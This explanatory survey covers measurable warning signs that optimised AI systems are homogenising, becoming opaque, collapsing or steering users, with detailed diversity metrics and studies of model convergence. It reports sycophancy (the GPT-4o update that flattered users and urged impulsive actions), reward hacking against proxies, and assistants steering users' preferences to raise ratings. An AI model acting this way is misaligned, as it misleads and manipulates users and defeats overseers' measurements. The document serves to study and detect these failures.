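# Measurable signs that an AI system is homogenising, becoming opaque, collapsing or steering people

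## The four trajectories and what would count as a sign of each

Optimisation, in machine learning, means repeatedly adjusting a system to increase a measured quantity, such as the share of answers that users like, the share of test questions the system gets right, or the minutes people spend on a page. Often the system becomes more useful as that quantity rises. When it doesn't, the system can go wrong in at least four ways. Its outputs can become more and more alike. People can lose the ability to follow its decisions. It can degrade the data or conditions it depends on. Or it can change the people who use it so that they become easier to please.

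Homogenising, opaque, collapsing and steering are short names for four trajectories, or directions in which a system and its surroundings change as optimisation continues. They are a way of sorting failures rather than an established taxonomy, and a real case can belong under several headings at once.

A trajectory can go badly even if every output passes inspection. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may still make other readings of the disagreement harder to consider. The paper does not claim that this is common, but the example shows why anyone looking for warning signs has to examine change over time.

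### The measured target and the intended goal

Suppose the owner of a news assistant, an app that answers questions about current events, wants readers to be well informed. Nobody can measure that from day to day, so the owner tracks reader ratings instead. Readers can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, and every month the developer retrains the assistant to raise the share of thumbs-up. Informed readers are the intended goal, and the thumbs-up share is the measured target, which researchers often call a proxy.

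At first the two agree, because clear and accurate answers get better ratings than muddled ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of large models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but the link breaks once the system produces kinds of output far from those that shaped the proxy.

Suppose a rating reflects an answer's quality plus something else, such as how much it flatters the reader's existing opinion. Among everyday answers, quality varies a lot and flattery only a little, so the better-rated of two answers is usually the better answer. But a developer who optimises hard is in effect picking the best-rated answer out of many thousands, and an answer can get the top rating just by being extremely flattering. Which of the two determines the top rating depends on how often each takes extreme values.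 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows mathematically that as extreme values of the discrepancy (here, flattery) become more common relative to those of the goal (quality), further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. The proofs hold for specific families of distributions, so they are only a guide to the general case.

This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with two curves. As optimisation gets stronger, the learned reward (a model's estimate of how people would rate an answer) keeps rising, while people's actual preference for the answers levels off or falls.

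The law has limits. A positive correlation in past data between the thumbs-up share and how well informed readers are describes only the answers that the assistant happened to give. Optimising for thumbs-up relies on a stronger claim, that the way of answering with the highest expected thumbs-up share would also leave readers best informed in expectation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the correlation does not establish this claim, but adds that it does not follow that every proxy turns harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a system with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo by pursuing an imperfect proxy, even where a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by pursuing the same one.

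Something close to the news assistant's problem occurred in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company initially thought that several changes had combined to cause the shift, and that user feedback had probably amplified it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week as that report, had put the problem down to too much focus on short-term feedback.

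### The four trajectories in one example

The news assistant is *homogenising* if its outputs, decisions or ideas become more alike, even if their average quality stays the same. Suppose readers like a calm summary with two opposing quotations and a hopeful last line. After a year of retraining on their ratings, the assistant covers a strike, a flood and a budget in that same format. Each answer may be good, so the loss is visible only when many answers are compared, or when rival assistants whose developers train on similar ratings are compared.

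The assistant also chooses which stories to put first. It becomes *opaque* if people can no longer follow or predict how it makes such decisions, even if the decisions are good. An editor might find that the reason printed beside each choice reads well but doesn't help predict the next one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an existing classification that treats people's inability to understand how a system decided as a separate risk from unfair treatment and stereotyping. The harm may stay hidden until something else goes wrong and nobody can find out why.

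*Collapsing* means that the system loses rare cases and then accuracy, because it degrades the data or conditions it depends on. This can happen through recursive training, in which the developer trains each new version partly on articles that the previous version wrote. It can also happen if the assistant draws so many readers away from local newspapers that the newspapers stop reporting, which leaves the assistant with less to draw on. Coverage of small-town court cases would disappear first, and mistakes about national politics would come later. Research on "model collapse" mainly covers the recursive case, and researchers disagree on what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications, including vanishing rare cases, shrinking variety and any rise in average error. They also argue that the most catastrophic predictions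 rest on unrealistic conditions, but that the threat to rare cases is real.

The assistant is *steering* if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences in ways that raise its measured score. Suppose partisan readers press thumbs-up more often than readers with mixed tastes. The assistant can then raise its share of thumbs-up ratings by writing better for the readers it has, or by turning mixed readers into partisan ones. The second can happen without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes formal work on recommender systems (programs that choose what a user sees next) in which the system has an incentive to move users toward preferences it can satisfy more easily.

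User ratings are a poor warning sign of steering, because steering can raise them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The conversations they flagged as having moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. The data are observational and concern potential rather than actual harm, so they do not show that Claude changed anyone, but they do show that a good rating is not evidence against it. Sharma and colleagues treat such distortion as a small-scale counterpart to gradual disempowerment, the scenario in which people lose influence over institutions as AI takes over more of the work.

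The four can occur together, and one can cause another. If the news assistant steers its readers toward the same tastes, their questions and ratings become more alike, and the next version, which learns from those ratings, has less variety to learn from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop of this sort, in which a model picks up beliefs from its users, the users take the model for an independent source, and both end up counting the same opinion twice. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, simulations, and data on real users' messages, which became less varied after new GPT versions were released, although in some cases variety rose. Collapse may also narrow the range of ideas in a society. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) mentions recent theoretical work in which models that train on one another's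 output gradually have this effect.

### Distributions, tails and entropy

Many of the measurements that could reveal these changes describe a *probability distribution*, which is a list of the possible outcomes and how often each one happens. Suppose 1,000 readers ask the news assistant about a planned railway. Of the answers, 500 focus mainly on the cost, 490 on the travel time, and 10 on a village that the line would cut in two. The distribution is the shares of 50%, 49% and 1%. The village answers are in its *tail*, the part containing rare cases.

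*Entropy* measures how hard it is to guess the next item. If every answer were about cost, a guess would always be right and the entropy would be zero. With two equally common answers, a guess would be right half the time and the entropy would be one bit. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the shares p, which comes to 1.07 bits for the railway answers.

| Version | Cost | Travel time | Village | Entropy |
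|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 490 | 10 | 1.07 bits |
| Update A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| Update B | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.52 bits |

Entropy hardly changes under update A, which removes the village altogether, but falls by half under update B, which keeps all ten village answers. Someone who tracked only entropy would worry about B and pass A, although A looks more like the start of a collapse. Entropy is an average, so common cases dominate it and rare cases need to be counted separately. Rare cases can matter a good deal to the people concerned. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes their loss as the erasure of cultures, languages and groups that the data already under-represent.

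### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly and compare over time. A benchmark can stop meeting this requirement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks that a benchmark still tell AI systems apart, which it cannot do once they all score near the top. The paper also warns that changing the AI model that does the scoring invalidates the earlier results.

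An indicator also needs a *baseline*, the value it would take if the suspected process were absent. Suppose the wording of the news assistant's answers becomes 15% less varied in the month of an election. The assistant may have narrowed, or the election may have dominated the news. Putting the same questions to a frozen copy of last year's version would help show which. The baseline for steering is much harder to get, because it is what readers would have come to think without the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines influence as the distance between people's expected preferences under the system and under a reference system, and acknowledges that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context. Li and colleagues describe the practical difficulty: if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the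 user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

An indicator's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. Even when both are high, most of the flagged cases can be harmless if real cases are rare. Suppose developers of news assistants release 1,000 updates, of which 20 start a harmful trajectory. An indicator with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of the 20. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless updates. Only 18 of the 67 flagged updates, about a quarter, are real cases.

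Making a monitor more sensitive does not necessarily help. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of whether AI models that watch video can warn of accidents, the more sensitive models gave more warnings but no more correct ones, because the extra warnings came before any risk was visible. One remedy is to decide in advance how many false alarms are tolerable. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) fixes the share of healthy responses that may set off a monitor of language models, then checks whether the monitor warns early more often than random alarms do.

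*Lead time* is the interval between an indicator's first reliable change and the harm it warns of. De Negri and colleagues study a model that slides into repeating itself until it has used up its allowance of text. A rule based only on response length identifies the failed responses almost perfectly, but it gives no advance warning because it goes off when the allowance is already gone. Lead times can be very short. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm for models that turn broadly harmful during training. In the 24 runs where both the danger and the alarm occurred, the alarm came before the danger in 4, at the same moment in 16 and after it in 4.

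The lead also depends on what it is measured against. If readers start to complain about the news assistant in week 10, the alarm goes off in week 12, and a survey in week 14 finds that readers are worse informed, then the alarm came two weeks before the survey found the harm but two weeks after readers had noticed a problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes this point about medical AI, where a system can seem to predict an illness long in advance when it is only picking up on what a doctor did after starting to suspect the illness.

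A steady measurement can also mislead. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) cites another researcher's case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known but missing measurement would have caught. OpenAI's failure seems to be of the second kind, because the company was researching related behaviour but had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

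### Why one falling number is not enough

Suppose the wording of the news assistant's answers has become steadily less varied over six months, measured against a proper baseline. Homogenising would produce this, as the assistant settles on the style that readers reward. Collapsing would too, as the assistant stops covering unusual subjects and no longer uses their vocabulary. Steering could also explain it, because readers whose interests the assistant has narrowed ask narrower questions and get narrower answers. Even growing opacity could contribute, if the reasons the assistant prints beside its choices shrink to a stock formula no longer related to those choices.

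Answers can also become more alike for innocent reasons. The assistant may have stopped making mistakes, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than right ones do. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where the ideal model returns only the correct answer. It also raises the possibility that variety moves from the set of answers into each answer. If every reply about the railway now covers cost, travel time and the village, the replies will be very similar, and each reader will be better informed than before.

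The harmless share of a fall in variety differs greatly between tasks. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the variety that a family of models lost because errors disappeared from the variety lost among correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up about 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test and less than 10% on one coding test. They also found that variety of wording can hold steady or rise while variety of meaning falls, so the number in the example could have risen while the assistant was homogenising.

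To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs further measurements for which they predict different results. If the fall disappears when only correct answers are counted, the assistant has mostly lost wrong answers. If the village answers have vanished while the common ones keep their old proportions, collapse becomes more likely. If the readers' questions narrowed before the answers did, while comparable people without the assistant kept asking questions as varied as before, steering becomes more likely. A *signature* is a pattern across several indicators that is expected under one trajectory and not under the others.

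## How varied one system's outputs are

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks each word partly at random. To measure how varied its answers are, an evaluator asks the question many times, compares the answers and combines the comparisons into a single number. The average of that number over hundreds of questions can serve as an indicator.

### Ways of comparing answers

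Suppose the news assistant answers the railway question 16 times. The simplest way to compare the answers is by their wording. The evaluator divides the number of different phrases in the 16 answers by the total number of phrases, so 16 copies of one answer score low. Long texts repeat phrases more than short ones, so this ratio understates the variety of long answers. Karouzos and colleagues corrected for length by dividing instead by the number of different phrases that a random text of the same length would contain.

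Two answers can make the same point without sharing a phrase. To compare meanings, evaluators use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The *mean pairwise distance*, a common measure of semantic diversity (variety of meaning), is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers (120 pairs for 16 answers). A value near 0 means that the answers all make much the same point.

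*Contradiction-based diversity* depends on whether the answers can be true together. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The pair's similarity is the first probability minus the second, and diversity is one minus the average similarity. Diversity is 0 if the answers all imply one another, about 1 if they are unrelated and above 1 if contradictions predominate. A high value can reflect factual inconsistency, as when an assistant gives a different opening date for the railway each time.

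### Effective numbers and the Vendi score

A mean distance is hard to interpret. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* that it is hard to tell whether an average similarity of 0.6 is high or low. The mean distance also rises by less each time variety doubles. If a large set of answers divides equally into groups that have nothing in common, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight.

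Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a remedy from ecology. The *effective number* of species in a population is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. It equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. The news assistant's railway answers have an entropy of 1.07 bits, so their effective number is 2.1. Update A, which removed the village, lowers this only to 2.0, while update B lowers it to 1.4, so effective numbers are as insensitive to rare cases as entropy is.

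Free text rarely falls into clear categories the way animals fall into species, so the Vendi score is calculated from the similarities between answers. The evaluator puts the similarity between each pair of answers in a square matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The *eigenvalues* of this matrix add up to 1, and each shows how much of the total one independent direction of variation accounts for. The score is the exponential of their entropy.

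For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix after division by two has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which reflects what the answers share, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which reflects how they differ. Their entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.325, and e^0.325 is about 1.38. The two answers are therefore as varied as 1.38 completely different ones. Two identical answers would score 1, and two with nothing in common would score 2.

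The score can't exceed the number of answers, so it is only comparable between samples of the same size. It also doesn't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does. A small sample can't show much about rare cases either. A subject that comes up in 1% of answers has only a 15% chance of appearing in a sample of 16, so measuring the loss of rare cases across model generations requires a different kind of count.

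*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures against three components of diversity: how many categories there are, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are from one another. (Update A reduces the first, and update B the second.) Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Each test collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for samples of 16.

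### What post-training did to Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measurements to Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of post-training. They compared 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value. For most tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

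All the models start from the same base model, which has had no post-training. The *Think* models, which reason in writing before they answer, and the *Instruct* models, which answer directly, both go through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning they learn to imitate example answers. In preference training they learn to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning they receive rewards, mostly for answers that a program can check. The *RL-Zero* models skip the first two stages.

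Averaged over the tasks, semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues computed both measures from the same embeddings, so the Vendi score does not independently confirm the drop. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both final models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Think model's 16 answers were equivalent to 1.3 different ones.

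Counting phrases alone would have missed most of this loss of semantic diversity. On the story task, the Think model's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Wording generally became more varied on open-ended tasks, though it narrowed on some tasks, such as GSM8K. Contradiction-based diversity fell less than semantic diversity on most tasks. On contested questions, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real plurality or incoherence.

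The losses came at different stages. The figures are percentages of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same three methods but different data, so the differences between them suggest that the data matter. The Think models imitated about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other AI models, while the Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources. However, Instruct training started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the comparison partly shows a narrowed model recovering. Both lines also ended with similar variety, so the data may have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

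The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they also improved much less. They got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K answers right, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97% of the time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning lowered the variety of final answers, especially on questions the model had not solved, so the 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. On the unsolved questions the model had no correct answer to settle on, so the loss can't be a by-product of getting them right.

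Writing out the reasoning might itself have narrowed the Think models' answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models answer without it, and concluded that variety did not recover. That holds for most tasks, but not for summaries. Without written reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one summary task and from 0.09 to 0.22 on another. The summaries also got much worse, so a rise in variety can be a symptom of failure. On the second task, the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

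### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

The main way to avoid mistaking improvement for narrowing is to measure variety twice, once across all the answers and once across only the correct ones. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the model has lost some of the ways it could answer correctly.

Karouzos and colleagues could do this for six tests whose answers a program can check. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers, using the study's reported averages.

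| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
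| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues quote slightly lower shares in their text for most tests, such as 57–64% for mathematics and the 83% already given for IFEval. Their 38% for MBPP is hard to reconcile with their own averages. A separate comparison of the structure of correct programs fits the higher figure better. In the Instruct model, the distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69, where 1 means no shared structure, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

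Semantic diversity across all answers fell by more than half on both HumanEval and IFEval, so the two tests look alike without the split. An alarm based on that drop would have been almost entirely false on HumanEval and almost entirely right on IFEval.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it gains less from voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common. Voting works only if the samples don't all make the same mistake. On GSM8K it raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93%. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that both got about 49% on MATH-Algebra. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

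The split leaves out every question to which the model gave fewer than two correct answers. On HumanEval the base model was right in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, so its correct answers come from a small set of problems, probably the easier ones, while the trained models' correct answers come from nearly all of them. Embeddings can also miss important variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither phrase counts nor embedding distances reliably detected whether two solutions to a mathematics problem took different approaches. Nobody can filter stories or political opinions for correctness, and these are where a loss of variety is most worrying. For contested questions, an evaluator would have to list the main positions and count how often each appears.

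Where all the good options are known, there is a second method, which compares a model's variety with the most that its accuracy allows. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used it on four variants of tic-tac-toe, in which a computer can work out every optimal move. Suppose a position has seven legal moves, three of them optimal. If a player chooses an optimal move with probability p, the highest possible entropy is

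h(p) + p × log₂3 + (1 − p) × log₂4,

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between good and bad moves. For a player who is right 90% of the time, this comes to about 2.1 bits. Even a perfect player can have 1.58 bits, by choosing equally among the three optimal moves. If a model always plays the same one of the three, its accuracy explains none of the missing 1.58 bits.

Sha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, fell well below this ceiling after fine-tuning on one optimal move per position. Training on all the optimal moves kept it closer. They estimated each entropy from only eight sampled moves, which gives somewhat low estimates, so the small sample could explain a small gap. It can't explain the large gaps for models that almost always repeated one move.

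### How early the loss appears

A model's outputs can lose variety before training improves its performance. In the board games, entropy dropped sharply in the first few passes through the training data, faster than accuracy rose, and some models played almost the same move every time long before they played well. Measuring only the finished models would not have shown that variety fell first.

Karouzos and colleagues measured Olmo 3 only at the end of each stage, so their results can't show when within a stage the loss began. The Think models had lost 62% of their semantic diversity by the end of the first stage, and reinforcement learning restored little of it. A developer who measures only after post-training may therefore be detecting a loss that happened two stages earlier. Frequent checks during fine-tuning, with the correct answers separated out, would give earlier warning. Neither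 study followed users, so it is unknown how long before any harm to users that warning would come.

### What the settings do to the readings

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. With their settings, the base model's semantic diversity was on average 11% lower than with the recommended settings, and its variety of wording was 18% lower. These differences are much smaller than a loss of 62%, but they are large enough to create a false trend if someone changes the temperature between two measurements. Raising the temperature doesn't simply restore the diversity that training removed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) raised it until most methods produced unintelligible text, and an AI judge often rated low-quality answers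 as less diverse in content and perspective.

The variety of a model's outputs also depends on the prompt. Shen and colleagues asked ten language models for analogies and found that requests for creative, diverse ones increased the distance between answers but tended to lower their quality. Even with such a request, the highest average distance was 0.49. An AI model sorted the analogies by subject area and found that a set of ten drew on only about two areas on average. Human checkers agreed with its sorting in 95% of the cases they reviewed. An evaluator tracking variety over time has to keep the prompt fixed, but adding a second prompt that asks for variety shows whether the model can produce alternatives that it doesn't give by default.

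Changing the embedding model changes the numbers but usually preserves the ranking. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) recalculated an effective number with a second embedding model. The values changed, but the two rankings of experimental settings had an average correlation of 0.91. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three embedding models, including the one used for Olmo 3, and found close agreement. Such agreement suggests that a result doesn't depend on the quirks of one embedding model, but the models can still all miss the same differences. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, all four embedding models tested missed differences in approach.

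Researchers can use these results to compare successive versions of a system under fixed settings, but the results don't establish how much variety is enough. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), part of a dispute over whether separate models give the same answers, also provides a human baseline for single models. It compares two answers from one model with answers from two different people to the same prompt. The model's answers were more alike in 285 of 299 combinations of model and language, and the gap hardly changed when the researchers cut long answers to 500 characters. One person asked twice would presumably repeat themselves too, but two different people are still the right comparison if the worry is that many users who would once have asked different people now ask the same system.

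## Whether separate systems give the same answers and make the same errors

A reader who finds one news assistant repetitive benefits from switching to a rival only if the rival gives different answers. Researchers measure the difference between systems in three main ways.

*Cross-model similarity* is how alike two models' answers to the same prompt are, usually measured by the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. *Error agreement* is how often two models choose the same wrong answer among the questions both get wrong. *Outcome homogenisation* is the tendency of separate systems to fail or reject the same people. One measure is the *systemic exclusion rate*, the share of people every system rejects.

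The three measurements can give different results. Ten assistants that describe the railway in nearly the same words have high cross-model similarity, but they may all be right. Assistants with very different styles may all give the same wrong opening date. Each measurement needs a baseline, because even models with nothing in common would sometimes agree, and researchers disagree about what the baseline should be.

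### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. Among the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, averaged 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

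Two descriptions of iPhone cases share a subject, a vocabulary and a format whoever writes them, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to two unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower figure as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from answers by 43 of the original models. The baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They grouped the answers by idea in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having an AI model label the texts. Pairs expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling, and 32% and 20% of these pairs, respectively, exceeded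 0.8, the threshold for convergence. A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

Some of the effect remains after accounting for this baseline. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. However, the 61% comes from pairs written by the same model, so it is better evidence of repetition within models than of similarity between them. The averages between different models start at 0.71, about the same as the different-idea baseline.

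Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's main example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the data that the original team shared, 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong mainly because it understated how similar the answers were. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might converge on that metaphor too. The re-analysis includes no human answers for comparison, because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the ones they collected in a pilot.

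*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* partly fills this gap. It compares 23 models with people who answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where people's were more alike. The human baseline has only about three answers per prompt. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, and the comparison between different models doesn't correct for length or check the result with a second embedding model.

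Models also give similar answers in a test that uses no embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. In the 20 categories with published records of what people name first, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of those 20 categories.

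The people were American students who, around 2004, listed as many examples as they could, so their task differed from the models'. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes repetition within a model with similarity between models. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the effective number of answers in the 14 categories with full human data was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Models that avoid the most common answer often give the second most common one. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A user who asks for something unusual may therefore get the same answer as many other users.

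### The same wrong answer

Two unconnected models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them, so they will often agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They used the published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, Stanford's Helm and one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

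| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected rate of agreement for Helm is one third because each question has three wrong answers. The expected rate is lower for Hugging Face, whose questions mostly have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than expected.

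Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on them more often, even if they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

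The link with accuracy has several possible explanations. The models may be converging as they improve. Alternatively, the few errors that accurate models still make may be concentrated on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

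Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct. On Helm, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

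### How many independent votes a group is worth

Suppose a newspaper asks ten models whether the railway will open on time and averages their answers. Averaging can't remove an error that all ten share, just as voting among one model's samples can't remove an error that all the samples share.

Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. If each of N models has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

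(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The average of M independent models would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to small language models answering two-choice questions about common misconceptions. Agents running the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. For models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

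Adding more agents barely helps, because the formula's value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.68 and 2.5 at 0.40. In simulated prediction markets, where agents bet on the answers, the measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as Begin and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 40. The markets were right 66% to 70% of the time, about as often as a single agent. None of the questions was a real forecast, and questions about misconceptions may make models' errors look more alike than they usually are.

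A low correlation isn't good in itself, since random guesses are uncorrelated. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 made ten agents equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters instead of 1.2, but each agent's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

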